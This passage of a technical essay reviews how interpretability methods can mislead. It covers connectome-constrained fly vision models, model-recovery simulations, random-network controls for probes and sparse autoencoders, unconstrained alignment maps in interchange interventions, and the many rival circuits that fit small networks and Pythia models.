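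Flies also turn when they see a stationary pattern that repeatedly brightens gradually and then darkens abruptly. Before running this test, Dhawan predicted that at least 35 of the 50 copies would report motion in the direction the fly turns, and that this direction would flip when the pattern was flipped. Only three copies matched the fly's direction on each version of the pattern. No copy matched it on both, and neither did any convolutional network. So both kinds of model fail to reproduce the fly's response to this stimulus.

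For the third comparison, Dhawan made small changes to a moving pattern, designed to mislead the network, and measured how large they had to be before the network output the opposite direction. Flyvis, which has biological wiring, needed changes of 0.21 to 0.27 times the pattern's contrast. The smallest convolutional networks mostly needed about 0.13, but the larger ones needed 0.15 to 0.25, so most of the gap closed without biological wiring. Even a large gap would not have shown that the wiring makes a network more robust, because the two kinds of network also differ in their decoders, how they handle time and how long they trained.

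### One connectome, many circuits

Dhawan then studied the internals of flyvis. The model has only 604 kinds of connection, so each can be disabled in turn to measure directly how much it matters. This takes too long in larger networks, so researchers use attribution methods, which estimate the effects from how sensitive the output is to small changes. In flyvis, Dhawan could check such estimates against the measured effects.

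The estimated importance of a connection depended on whether disabling it meant setting its signal to zero or replacing it with its average over other films. Dhawan compared estimates with measurements using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.872 when both used the average, but 0.126 when the estimate used zero and the measurement used the average. The mismatched estimates were still good at finding the most important connections. They scored a connection in the true top 20 above one outside it about 93% of the time, compared with 97% for matched estimates. A change of method can therefore make the estimated sizes of effects unreliable even though the estimates still help identify the most important connections.

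With a poor choice of replacement values, even a circuit that cannot transmit the input can fit. Dhawan replaced disabled signals with their averages over the same film that was used as the model's input. In 16 of 20 cases, a search then found a very small circuit, typically of four or five connections, that reproduced the full model's output on at least six of eight clips. But 13 of those 16 circuits had no path from the light-sensitive cells to the decoder, so no visual input could have travelled through them, although the averages themselves carried information about the film.

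Even a single method found different circuits in different copies of the model. Dhawan searched for small sets of cell types that could preserve the motion tuning of the T4 and T5 cells when all other types were silenced. The search succeeded in 25 of the 50 copies. Mi1 appeared in every successful set and TmY15 in 23 of them, but much of the rest varied. The standard motion pathway from fly anatomy was sufficient in only four copies, although in 35 copies it scored higher than all 20 random sets of the same size.

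The count of 25 depends on a lenient criterion. The search accepted a set if the cells kept their preferred directions and enough of their selectivity, however strongly or weakly they responded. Dhawan later added a limit on how much the responses could change in size for the first six copies where the search had succeeded, and only two of the six sets still passed.

With T4 and T5 silenced, 40 copies reproduced their normal output on at most two of the eight clips, eight copies on three or four, and two copies on six. The last two copies may not detect motion without T4 and T5 in the way a fly might, because the decoder reads 34 cell types and can draw on the others. But a researcher who had studied only one of those two copies would have reached a very different conclusion from one who had studied a typical copy.

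Most copies also failed to get the directions right. Across the eight subtypes of T4 and T5 in 50 copies, the preferred direction was within 45 degrees of the one in living flies in 190 of the 400 cases. Random directions would give about 100. The match to the fly that Lappalainen and colleagues reported is real, but it holds better for their best-performing copies than for a copy chosen at random.

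### Twenty models, one of which is right

Researchers studying a fly can test a model against recordings they did not use to build it, but they do not have a complete list of possible mechanisms with the true one marked. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) created an artificial case in which they had such a list. They wanted to know whether the vision model that best predicts human judgements is the one whose internal representations are most like ours.

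The judgements come from an experiment in which people saw three photographs of objects and chose the odd one out. Avitan and Golan used about 4.5 million of these choices and 20 neural networks that process images. Each network turns a photograph into a list of p activations. To predict a choice, they multiplied this list by a table of p × p adjustable weights, called W, so that each number in the new list is a weighted sum of all the old ones. They then measured the similarity S of two photographs by multiplying their new lists together entry by entry and adding up the results. The odd one out should be the photograph that is not in the most similar pair:

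P(a is the odd one out) = e^(S_bc/T) / [e^(S_ab/T) + e^(S_ac/T) + e^(S_bc/T)]

The map W is meant to make the comparison fair to a network that represents the same features of objects as people do but gives them different weights. Without W, such a network would score badly for that reason alone. But for a network with 1,024 activations per photograph, W has 1,048,576 parameters. Here too the count overstates the freedom, since the similarities depend on W only through its product with its own transpose, which has about half as many independent entries.

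The number T controls how random the simulated choices are. People often disagree about the odd one out, and a simulation without that disagreement would make the networks too easy to tell apart. In a separate set of 1,000 triplets, each judged by about 30 people, the majority choice of the others predicted a person's choice 67.8% of the time. Avitan and Golan set T for each network so that its simulated choices would be as predictable as people's.

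Avitan and Golan then treated each network in turn as the correct model. After fitting it to the human choices, they used it to generate artificial choices for new triplets. They then fitted new maps for all 20 networks, including the source, to these artificial choices and tested them on photographs that they had not used for fitting. If predictive accuracy identifies the right representation, the source should predict the artificial choices best. They ran 600 such comparisons for each size of data set.

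Random guessing would identify the network that generated the data 5% of the time. With a few thousand artificial choices, the network that predicted them best was the one that had generated them in less than 20% of tests, and with 100,000 choices, in less than half. The rate levelled off below 80%, even with 4.2 million choices, and adding ten more networks lowered it to about 70%. The errors also followed a pattern, with OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50 often predicting best when another network had generated the data.

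Differences in parameter count do not explain this. When Avitan and Golan reduced every network to 500 features, so that each had a map of the same size, recovery did not improve. Recovery depended more on how much the map had to change a network's pattern of similarities to match people's. Networks that had needed large changes were harder to recover as sources, probably because such a network must relearn the whole change from noisy choices, while a rival that already resembles people starts closer to the target pattern.

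Restricting the map makes the networks easier to tell apart but worse at predicting people's choices. The table gives the accuracy of three of the 20 networks on those choices, where guessing would give 33.3%.

| Map | Free parameters | CLIP ResNet-50 | ViT L/16 | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 47.8% | 53.7% | 36.9% |
| Rescale each feature | p | 55.8% | 55.6% | 39.9% |
| Combine into 30 new features | 30 × p | 59.4% | 59.4% | 51.2% |
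| Full map | p × p | 59.6% | 59.3% | 50.7% |

ViT L/16 is almost six points ahead of CLIP ResNet-50 without a map, but only 0.3 points separate them with the full map, even though ViT L/16 learned to classify images and CLIP ResNet-50 learned to match images with captions. Avitan and Golan found that, across all 20 networks, more flexible maps raised predictive accuracy and lowered the chance of identifying the source network. A researcher who chose the map by accuracy alone would therefore pick one that makes it harder to tell which network is right.

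The same trade-off affects the alignment maps used in interchange interventions. The best fit can still be strong evidence if one of 20 equally likely candidates is correct and the method identifies it nearly 80% of the time. But in a real experiment none of the candidates is the human visual system, so the method could at most find the closest one. The simulations also cover only one task, and Avitan and Golan do not claim that the trade-off is equally severe for brain recordings.

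### What the constraints are good for

Constraints can help much more when they bear directly on what researchers want to infer. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this with small artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They fixed which connections each original network had, retrained everything else and compared the responses of matching neurons. The median correlation was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed and 0.38 when 80% did. When they also used noisy estimates of the connections' strengths, it was above 0.9 at every density. A sparse network has fewer ways to do the task, so retraining is more likely to find the original one.

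The fly's connectome left more than one possibility open, but each was specific enough to test. In copies of flyvis where T4c prefers upward motion, Mi4 cells respond to light getting brighter and Mi9 cells to light getting darker. In copies where T4c prefers downward motion, these responses are reversed. An experimenter can measure the responses of these cells in a living fly to find out which group of copies is wrong. *From Connectome to Computation*, a thesis on the flyvis work, grouped copies whose neurons behaved alike and found that a few such measurements were enough to identify the copies with correct predictions.

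A standard network trained on the same films cannot be tested this way, because none of its units stands for a particular cell. Flyvis also predicts the behaviour of cells that nobody had characterised. For example, it predicts that a type called TmY3 detects moving bright edges, even though TmY3 receives no input from other cells known to detect motion. If so, the fly has a second route for detecting motion, separate from T4 and T5. A recording from TmY3 could show that this prediction is wrong.

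## Explanations that also fit random networks

Flyvis could predict which of the fly's cells respond to light getting brighter even when its free parameters had random values, so training explains little of that success. Interpretability researchers can run the same check on a language model with random weights. Such a model has learned nothing, so any account of a learned mechanism inside it is wrong. If a method often gives such accounts good scores, premise 2 fails for that method.

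### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Under the standard analysis of the time, activity in parts of its brain significantly predicted the emotional situations. The analysis tested many small volumes of the brain separately without correcting for the number of tests, so some were likely to pass by chance.

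*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case in which researchers run a full analysis on a system they know lacks the relevant mechanism and still get an explanation. Its simplest example uses BERT, a Google language model, with random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for patterns in its activations that correlated with positive or negative sentiment. Several patterns passed the usual 5% significance threshold. As with the salmon, correcting for the number of tests should remove them.

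A probe trained on the same random activations also predicted the sentiment of reviews outside its training set, and correcting for multiple tests would not remove that result. A random network scrambles its input but keeps information about it. If "awful" always produces a similar pattern in the activations, a probe can learn to associate that pattern with bad reviews.

A larger experiment used 1,000 sentences to compare probes on the trained BERT with probes on 100 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but on no layer were they significantly better than probes on the random copies. The trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, and an even larger experiment might have confirmed it, so the result does not prove that training added nothing. But most researchers would have taken the comparison with guessing as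 good evidence that BERT had learned to represent sentiment, even though the random copies did about as well.

In the same test for parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already present in the embeddings, the lists of numbers the model first uses to represent each token. The probe's accuracy on those layers is evidence that their activations contain this information, but not that the layers compute it.

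A third experiment had a clearer positive result. Probes were used to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using activations from Pythia-160m, an open language model. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through layers with random weights lowered the figure to about 38%, while passing them through the trained layers raised it slightly above 45%. By the end of the model, the gap between trained and random layers was about 25 times the spread among the random ones. The model had therefore learned something about geography beyond what was in its embeddings, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

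### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four problems that researchers often group together as fragility:

- **Estimation error:** the explanation depends on chance, such as the random seed or the sample of prompts, or researchers ran many tests without correcting for them.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits poorly.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
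- **Mismatch between quantity and claim:** the score measures something other than what the researchers conclude from it.

The salmon is an example of estimation error. The random BERT combines estimation error with a mismatch, because a probe measures what the activations contain, but researchers may report it as measuring what the network computes. Random networks are good at exposing such mismatches. They are much less useful for detecting non-identifiability, since two incompatible accounts can both fit a trained network and both fail on a random one.

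It can be hard to tell which problem is present. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. Only 30% of the features were shared across seeds when the SAEs had a dictionary of about 131,000 features for one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B. The mismatch could be estimation error, which more data might reduce. It could also arise because many dictionaries describe the activations equally well, in which case more data would not pick out one of them. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

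### Readable features without training

In *Sanity checks for saliency maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) found that maps of the parts of an image that supposedly matter to an image-recognition network can still look plausible after its weights are randomized. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same check to sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

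An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers often ask a language model to describe them. The model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a short description. To score the description, researchers highlight words in other passages, including some words that activate the feature and some that don't. A language model then tries to tell the two kinds apart using only the description. The score is the chance that it ranks a word that activates the feature above one that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect description gives 1.

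Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and sampled 100 features from each SAE. They compared each trained model with three random versions. The first used the model's initial weights from before training. The second replaced all the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread, and the third did the same but kept the trained embeddings. They also ran the trained model on noise by giving each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

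In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the scores for noise stayed near 0.5. In many settings, the SAEs also reconstructed the activations of the random models about as well as those of the trained models. High scores seem to require a consistent link between words and activations, which a network has before any training.

Trained and random versions differed more in score in the smaller models, and earlier work on single-layer transformers had found that such scores separated the two well. But researchers mostly want to use SAEs on large models, where Heap and colleagues found the smallest difference.

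The features did differ between the random and trained models. Those from random models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. A feature that is active only on "Tuesday" is easy to describe, so its description will score well. In the trained models, but not the random ones, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. However, a wide range alone doesn't show abstraction, because features from the noise version also responded to many different tokens.

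Heap and colleagues point out that the SAEs may have described the random networks correctly. Most words are rare, so text already has the sparse structure that SAEs are built to find, and a random network may largely preserve it. In that case the SAEs found real features of the text, and a high score is good evidence that someone can describe when a feature is active but poor evidence that the model learned it.

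### An alignment map for every algorithm

Interchange interventions should be harder to fool, because they change the activations and check how the network responds. But researchers seldom know in advance which activations hold a variable of the proposed algorithm, so they train the alignment map to find it. With the usual method, called distributed alignment search, each swap has four steps:

1. Run the network on the base and the source, and record the activations at one layer.
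2. Use the map to translate both sets of activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variable.
3. Copy those coordinates from the source to the base.
4. Reverse the map, put the resulting activations into the network and let the later layers compute an answer.

Training adjusts the map to make the answers match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. The researchers then measure IIA on new swaps. The map has to be reversible, but causal abstraction, the theory behind the method, doesn't limit how complicated the map can be.

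Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, a perfect map exists between any algorithm that solves a task and any network that solves it, under these assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible answer.
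- The network has room for the algorithm: each variable can have its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate left over in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions, and both are plausible. Sutter and colleagues proved that the second holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, ignoring rounding. They also found no two inputs with the same activations among 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network. The third can fail in a language model that cannot produce certain tokens, but this seems rare in practice.

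The proof builds a map that works like a lookup table. It first gives each set of activations that an input can produce a code in which each coordinate alone identifies the whole set. This is possible because there are only countably many such sets, while the real numbers are uncountable. Since no two inputs share the same activations, each coordinate also identifies the input, and therefore the value of every variable in the algorithm.

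A swap then combines some coordinates from the source with the rest from the base. If the two inputs differ, no ordinary input has this mixed code, so the map can pair it with any unused set of activations. The mixed code identifies both inputs, which determine the answer that the algorithm predicts after the swap. By the third assumption, some sets of activations lead to that answer, and the map pairs the mixed code with one of them. There are always enough unused sets for each mixed code to get its own, so the map remains reversible.

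Suppose the base is the IOI sentence about Mary and John, and the algorithm predicts that the swap will change the answer from "Mary" to "John". The map only has to turn the mixed code into activations that make the network answer "John". It does not matter how the network normally chooses between the names, because the map has already computed the answer.

If there are no limits on the maps, any algorithm that gives the right answers is certain to fit, even a wrong one, so a perfect IIA should not raise confidence in the proposed algorithm.

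### Perfect scores from random language models

The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples. It also does not apply to random networks, because they do not solve the task. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of different complexity on both trained and random networks. The simplest maps used the neurons as they were. Linear maps could rotate the activations, so a variable could be spread over many neurons. Non-linear maps were small reversible neural networks.

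In their first task, the network received two pairs of inputs and had to answer yes if the inputs matched within both pairs or within neither, and no otherwise. One proposed algorithm computes whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. With linear maps, this algorithm's IIA fell sharply in the last of the network's three layers, which would suggest that the comparisons are easier to find in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, the IIA was close to perfect in every layer, and the apparent difference between layers disappeared.

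On a small network with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% in the best of five runs, compared with about 50% for guessing. With this map, the untrained network behaved as if it computed the two comparisons.

A third candidate algorithm, which stores the first input and does everything else in one step, did not fit. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. A perfect map for it exists, according to the theorem, and a non-linear map did fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly, but it could not fit 1.28 million. Even a non-linear map can therefore fail to fit some algorithms if its size is limited, though those algorithms are not guaranteed to be the wrong ones.

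For the IOI task, Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm's one variable records whether the sentence has the pattern "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to". The algorithm answers B in the first case and A in the second. The models only had to choose between the two names, so guessing would again be right about half the time.

Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. After training, the two smallest models still had not learned the task, but the maps fitted them too, though less well. In a check on five versions of the largest model with different seeds, the maps fitted most of them, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that the one clear failure came from poor training of the map.

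As the 410-million-parameter model learned, simpler maps could fit it. It began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer non-linear map fitted it almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later, and linear maps came close only once training had finished. Their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. So the simplest map that fits may give some information about what the model has learned, even when the best score gives none.

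The random models' perfect scores also depended on how the researchers divided the data. The test sentences were new in a sense that most researchers would have accepted, but they contained names that the map had seen in training. When Sutter and colleagues tested the largest model on names that the map had never seen, even complex maps failed on the random version. On the trained version, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear map did reasonably well. This suggests that the maps for the random model had learned facts about particular names, while those for the trained model relied on something more general, a difference that the earlier test did not reveal.

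### Restricting the map to rotations

One response is to allow only linear maps, as most researchers already do. A linear map cannot act as a lookup table for every pair of inputs, so it should fit fewer wrong algorithms.

Sutter and colleagues provide good evidence for this from networks whose algorithm they knew. The task has three pairs of inputs, and the answer is yes if the middle pair matches and at least one outer pair matches. One algorithm, called And-Or-And, checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then answers yes if either check succeeds. The other, And-Or, checks whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one outer pair matches, then answers yes if both checks succeed. The two algorithms always give the same answer, so nobody could use ordinary outputs to tell which one a network runs.

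The researchers trained two networks, one to use each algorithm, by rewarding them for responding correctly to swaps in their second layer. From that layer on, linear maps gave the right algorithm an IIA of about 1, while the wrong one scored about 0.75 in the first network and 0.65 in the second. With non-linear maps, the right and wrong algorithms scored almost the same, so premise 2 largely held here only when the maps were linear.

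But this test favoured linear maps, because training had put the variables in separate groups of neurons. If a network stores a variable non-linearly, a test that uses only linear maps can make the correct account look wrong. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes small networks that stored variables non-linearly after being trained to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a magnitude, so one direction could hold the same symbol at several positions.

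Geiger and colleagues know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly. They add that later parts of a network can easily read linearly stored information, which is a reason to expect networks to store it that way. But most searches for causal variables have used linear maps, so they were unlikely to find any stored non-linearly.

Linear maps can also be too flexible. Sutter and colleagues found that they sometimes reached an IIA above the network's own accuracy, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task. In Avitan and Golan's simulations, comparing vision models through a full linear map to human judgements often favoured the wrong model. A rotation has less freedom than that map, which could also stretch and combine activations, but the result shows that making a map linear does not guarantee that it is restricted enough.

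Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma. Without a limit on the map, even a perfect IIA is no evidence for the algorithm, but choosing a limit requires assumptions about how networks store information, which is one of the things researchers hoped to learn from the method. They recommend linear maps when there is a separate reason to think the variable is stored linearly. That reason would make premise 2 much more plausible. Otherwise, a good IIA supports the algorithm only if the assumption about storage is correct.

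### Implementing an algorithm without being explained by it

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle similarly argued that if any match between a physical object's states and a program's states counts as running the program, far too many objects run far too many programs. David Chalmers answered that the object's parts must also affect one another as the program requires. Geiger and colleagues regard the new theorem as a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument, because swaps under the constructed map have exactly the effects the algorithm predicts.

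They still accept the conclusion. In their view, a network implements an algorithm if some map, however strange, lets a researcher control the network in the algorithm's terms. They deny only that every such algorithm explains the network.

One of their examples shows how weak this notion of implementation is. The task is to check whether the items in each of two pairs match, and then whether the two results are the same. The circuit computes the final answer in one step from all four inputs. A separate part checks whether the first pair match, but nothing uses its result, and no part compares the second pair on its own. The final answer and the first comparison together determine whether the second pair match, so a map can define the missing variable from the other two. The circuit then counts as implementing the algorithm that makes both comparisons. To "set" one of these variables, though,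 a researcher has to replace the rule by which the circuit computes its answer.

Geiger and colleagues argue that an explanation should also help predict what a system will do in new situations. Suppose a child can do the comparison task with shapes and faces. If the child does it by making two comparisons and then comparing the results, the child should also be able to do it with arrows instead of faces, as long as the child can tell up from down. A contrived map gives no reason to expect this, because it was built to fit the inputs already seen.

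Geiger and colleagues also stress that the contrived maps were hard to learn. This holds for the algorithm that stores the first input, which the non-linear maps never fitted, but not in general, since the maps fitted IOI perfectly in random language models.

Their reply makes claims about implementation so easy to satisfy that almost any algorithm with the right answers would count as correct, so it does not restore premise 2 for those claims. A researcher who reports only that a network implements an algorithm in this sense is probably right but tells readers very little. The reply does help with claims about explanation, because it requires a test that wrong accounts might fail. The test with new names is a modest example, since the random model failed it and the trained model passed.

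### Choosing a control

A control can show how easily a wrong account could have reached a given score, but "random network" refers to several controls that test different things. The table lists the controls that these studies used or that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends.

| Control | What stays the same | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | Only the possible answers | Is there any information to find? |
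| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its activations | Could the method fit labels that have nothing to do with the text? |
| New noise for every token | The trained weights | Does the score depend on the text? |
| All weights random | The network's design and the text | Does the score depend on training? |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | The design, the text and the embeddings | Do the trained layers add to what the embeddings contain? |
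| One part of the network random | All other weights | Does the result depend on what that part learned? |
| Versions saved during training | The design and the text | Does the score rise as the model learns the task? |
| Random rotation of the activations | All the information in them | Does the result depend on individual neurons? |
| Network trained to use a rival algorithm | The task and the right answers | Can the method tell the two algorithms apart? |

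The geography experiment shows why the choice of control matters. Comparing the model with random guessing would have credited it with everything in its embeddings. The experiment instead compared it with a model that had trained embeddings but random layers, which showed how much the later layers had added. The kind of random weights can matter too. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, models whose random weights had the same spread as the trained ones resembled the trained models more closely than the original untrained versions did, so they are the stricter control. Heap and colleagues suspect that the size of the weights was responsible.

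The control also needs the same chance to succeed. If researchers try ten maps on a trained network and report the best, they should do the same for each random network, with the same amount of data and the same kind of map. They can then report how often the random networks did as well:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

If none of 100 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty networks are enough to get p below 0.05 if none matches. The test can take little extra compute, since several of the controls reuse activations the researchers have already recorded and don't require retraining the language model.

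A small p shows that the difference is unlikely to be luck, but not that it is large, so readers also need the scores. Suppose an algorithm has an IIA of 0.95 on a trained network and an average of 0.85 on random ones, where guessing gives 0.50. The trained network covers 90% of the distance from guessing to a perfect score (0.45 / 0.50), and about 67% of the distance from the random networks' average to a perfect score (0.10 / 0.15). The second figure is the better guide to what training contributed, but it doesn't show how well the random networks did, so a paper should give all three scores.

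Researchers can use random networks to measure how often an account fits when there is no learned mechanism, but not how often it fits when the network has learned a different one, which is usually the more realistic way for an account to be wrong. A linear map might fail on every random network and still fit a trained network that uses a rival algorithm. The experiment with And-Or-And and And-Or tested this directly, but only because the researchers could train a network to use each algorithm. To run a similar test on a large language model, they would first have to think of a rival algorithm.

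## How many different mechanisms fit equally well

A computer can list nearly every algorithm that a network with six hidden neurons might be running, but nobody can do this for a large language model. Researchers have therefore used such small networks to test premise 3, that no incompatible account fits the network as well as the proposed one does.

### When two accounts conflict

Statisticians call a model identifiable if enough data would determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux and colleagues apply the word to neural networks, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that satisfies the chosen criteria. Two explanations can satisfy the criteria without conflicting. For example, one explanation of a pocket calculator may describe its arithmetic and another its transistors, and both can be true. Méloux and colleagues therefore call two explanations incompatible only if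 they explain the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification, but name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

Some accounts differ only in wording. For two switches, "at least one switch is on" and "the switches are not both off" state the same condition. Similarly, two algorithms describe the same computation if every step of one corresponds to a step of the other in the same neurons. They differ in substance if they predict different results for some change to those neurons. Two accounts that name different locations may also both be partly right, because a network can compute the same value in two places.

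### Every circuit in a six-neuron network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test every possible circuit. They tested each one by deleting everything outside it and running what was left. Of all the circuits, 85 computed XOR without error.

They then looked for ways to read each circuit as a set of logic gates. A reading assigns each neuron a gate, whose inputs are the neurons that feed it, and a cut-off above which the neuron's activation counts as true. A reading is consistent if every neuron matches its gate's output for every input to the circuit. The 85 circuits averaged 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in all. This is an undercount because the search ignored gates spread over several neurons.

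For a second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues listed all 24 interpretations of one circuit. Three are below, with the function assigned to each neuron restated in terms of the two inputs.

| Neuron | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (first layer) | Is at least one input 0? | Is at least one input 0? | Are both inputs 0? |
| Q (first layer) | Are both inputs 0? | Are both inputs 0? | Is at least one input 0? |
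| R (second layer) | Are the inputs equal? | Are both inputs 1? | Are the inputs equal? |
| S (second layer) | Is at least one input 0? | Do the inputs differ? | Is at least one input 0? |
| Output | The opposite of R | The same as S | The opposite of R |

All three readings fit because activations come in degrees. P and Q are both most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one is 1, and least active when both are 1. Either neuron detects that at least one input is 0 if the cut-off is low, or that both are 0 if it is high. Readings 1 and 3 give the two neurons opposite roles.

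Readings 1 and 2 describe different mechanisms. In reading 1 the answer depends on R and the network could do without S, while in reading 2 the answer depends on S and the network could do without R. A researcher could test this by changing R alone, but a reading only has to match the network on ordinary inputs to count as consistent.

### Starting from the algorithm

Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for neurons that carry out its steps. Méloux and colleagues tested each match with interchange interventions, which do change individual neurons, and accepted only a perfect IIA. They tried just two algorithms on the first XOR network, and both fitted perfectly, in 159 ways in total. The maps only assigned gates to neurons and set cut-offs, unlike the unlimited maps in Sutter and colleagues' theorem.

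On the second network they tried 56 formulas for XOR, and four fitted perfectly. Three of these, for inputs A and B, are:

1. (A or B) and not (A and B)
2. not [(A and B) or (neither A nor B)]
3. not [(A and B) or (neither A nor B)], and also (A or B)

Formulas 1 and 2 describe the same computation using the same two neurons. In formula 1, a neuron's activation means "A or B". Formula 2 reverses yes and no, so the activation means "neither A nor B".

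Formula 3 describes a genuinely different mechanism from formula 1. In formula 3, the network computes the full answer in the second layer, then uses another first-layer neuron to check again that at least one input is 1. This check doesn't change the output on ordinary inputs. But if a researcher forced the second-layer neuron to "yes" while both inputs were 0, the output would still be 0 under formula 3, whereas it would be 1 if the network simply passed that neuron's value on.

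The fourth formula is a rewording of the third, so the four formulas describe only two computations. Méloux and colleagues excluded formulas that differ only in the order of their terms, but not rewordings like these, so their totals overstate the number of real rivals, perhaps by a lot. Premise 3 is still false for this network, because one real rival is enough to refute it.

### Larger networks and several tasks

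The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches between algorithms and neurons rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

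Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer on one to six logic gates at once, with a separate output for each gate. Both counts fell as the number of gates rose to four, then showed no clear trend. The researchers had expected a decline because a network with more tasks has less spare capacity and may use a smaller part of itself for each one. Language models do many things, which is some reason to hope that they allow fewer explanations than a network trained only on XOR, but they are also far larger, which is a reason to expect more.

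Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not search all of it, so they searched only its last few layers, which had three neurons each, using the signals those layers normally receive as input. They found 3,209 circuits there that fitted perfectly. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could be joined to each of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuits or at least 3,209.

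These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not arise in language models. But they think anyone who believes it disappears at larger scales needs to show why.

### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for this problem in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model had to continue with the target. They grouped the words into four bands by their frequency in the models' training data. They tested each band separately and then a mix of all four, with the same copying rule in every condition.

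They found the circuits with ACDC, a method that tests connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the model's output. Using three sets of prompts per condition gave 15 circuits for each model and 75 in all.

In the largest model, running the search again on similar words changed the circuit almost as much as switching to rarer or more common words. Two circuits from the same frequency band had on average 38.5% of their combined connections in common, compared with 36.6% for two circuits from different bands.

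To test whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those that appeared in only one. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the condition they came from and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original condition, so connections that supposedly specialised in rare words helped nearly as much with common words.

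In the four models above 70 million parameters, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The connections found in all five recovered 71% in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. The larger models probably have several routes for the same information, and the search keeps a different one each time. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results, with a gain on other conditions that was 94% to 99% of the gain on the original condition.

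A test that could never detect a difference would also have given these results, so the researchers built a case with two known mechanisms. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a token at the start of the prompt. One rule was to copy the word that followed an earlier appearance of the last word. The other was to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training. In six networks, disabling groups of components confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and that using the table depended on MLPs.

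Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their combined connections and worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules shared 21%, and the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit under the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms.

But this control was easier than the problem that premise 3 raises. The two rules give different answers to the same prompt, so a circuit for one should fail on the other. The rival accounts that matter most give the same answers, as And-Or-And and And-Or did in Sutter and colleagues' experiment, and testing circuits on each other's prompts might not distinguish them.

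Bayat Makou and colleagues found two further pieces of evidence for a single mechanism. Swapping activations between prompts from different bands worked as well as swapping them within a band. The core also contained an unusually large share of the heads that attend to the previous token. In the three largest models, the same was true of the induction heads, which use the output of those previous-token heads to continue a repeated sequence. Together these results make it likely that the models copy rare and common words in the same way, but they don't show that only one algorithm fits what the core does.

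### How strict scoring affects the number of rivals

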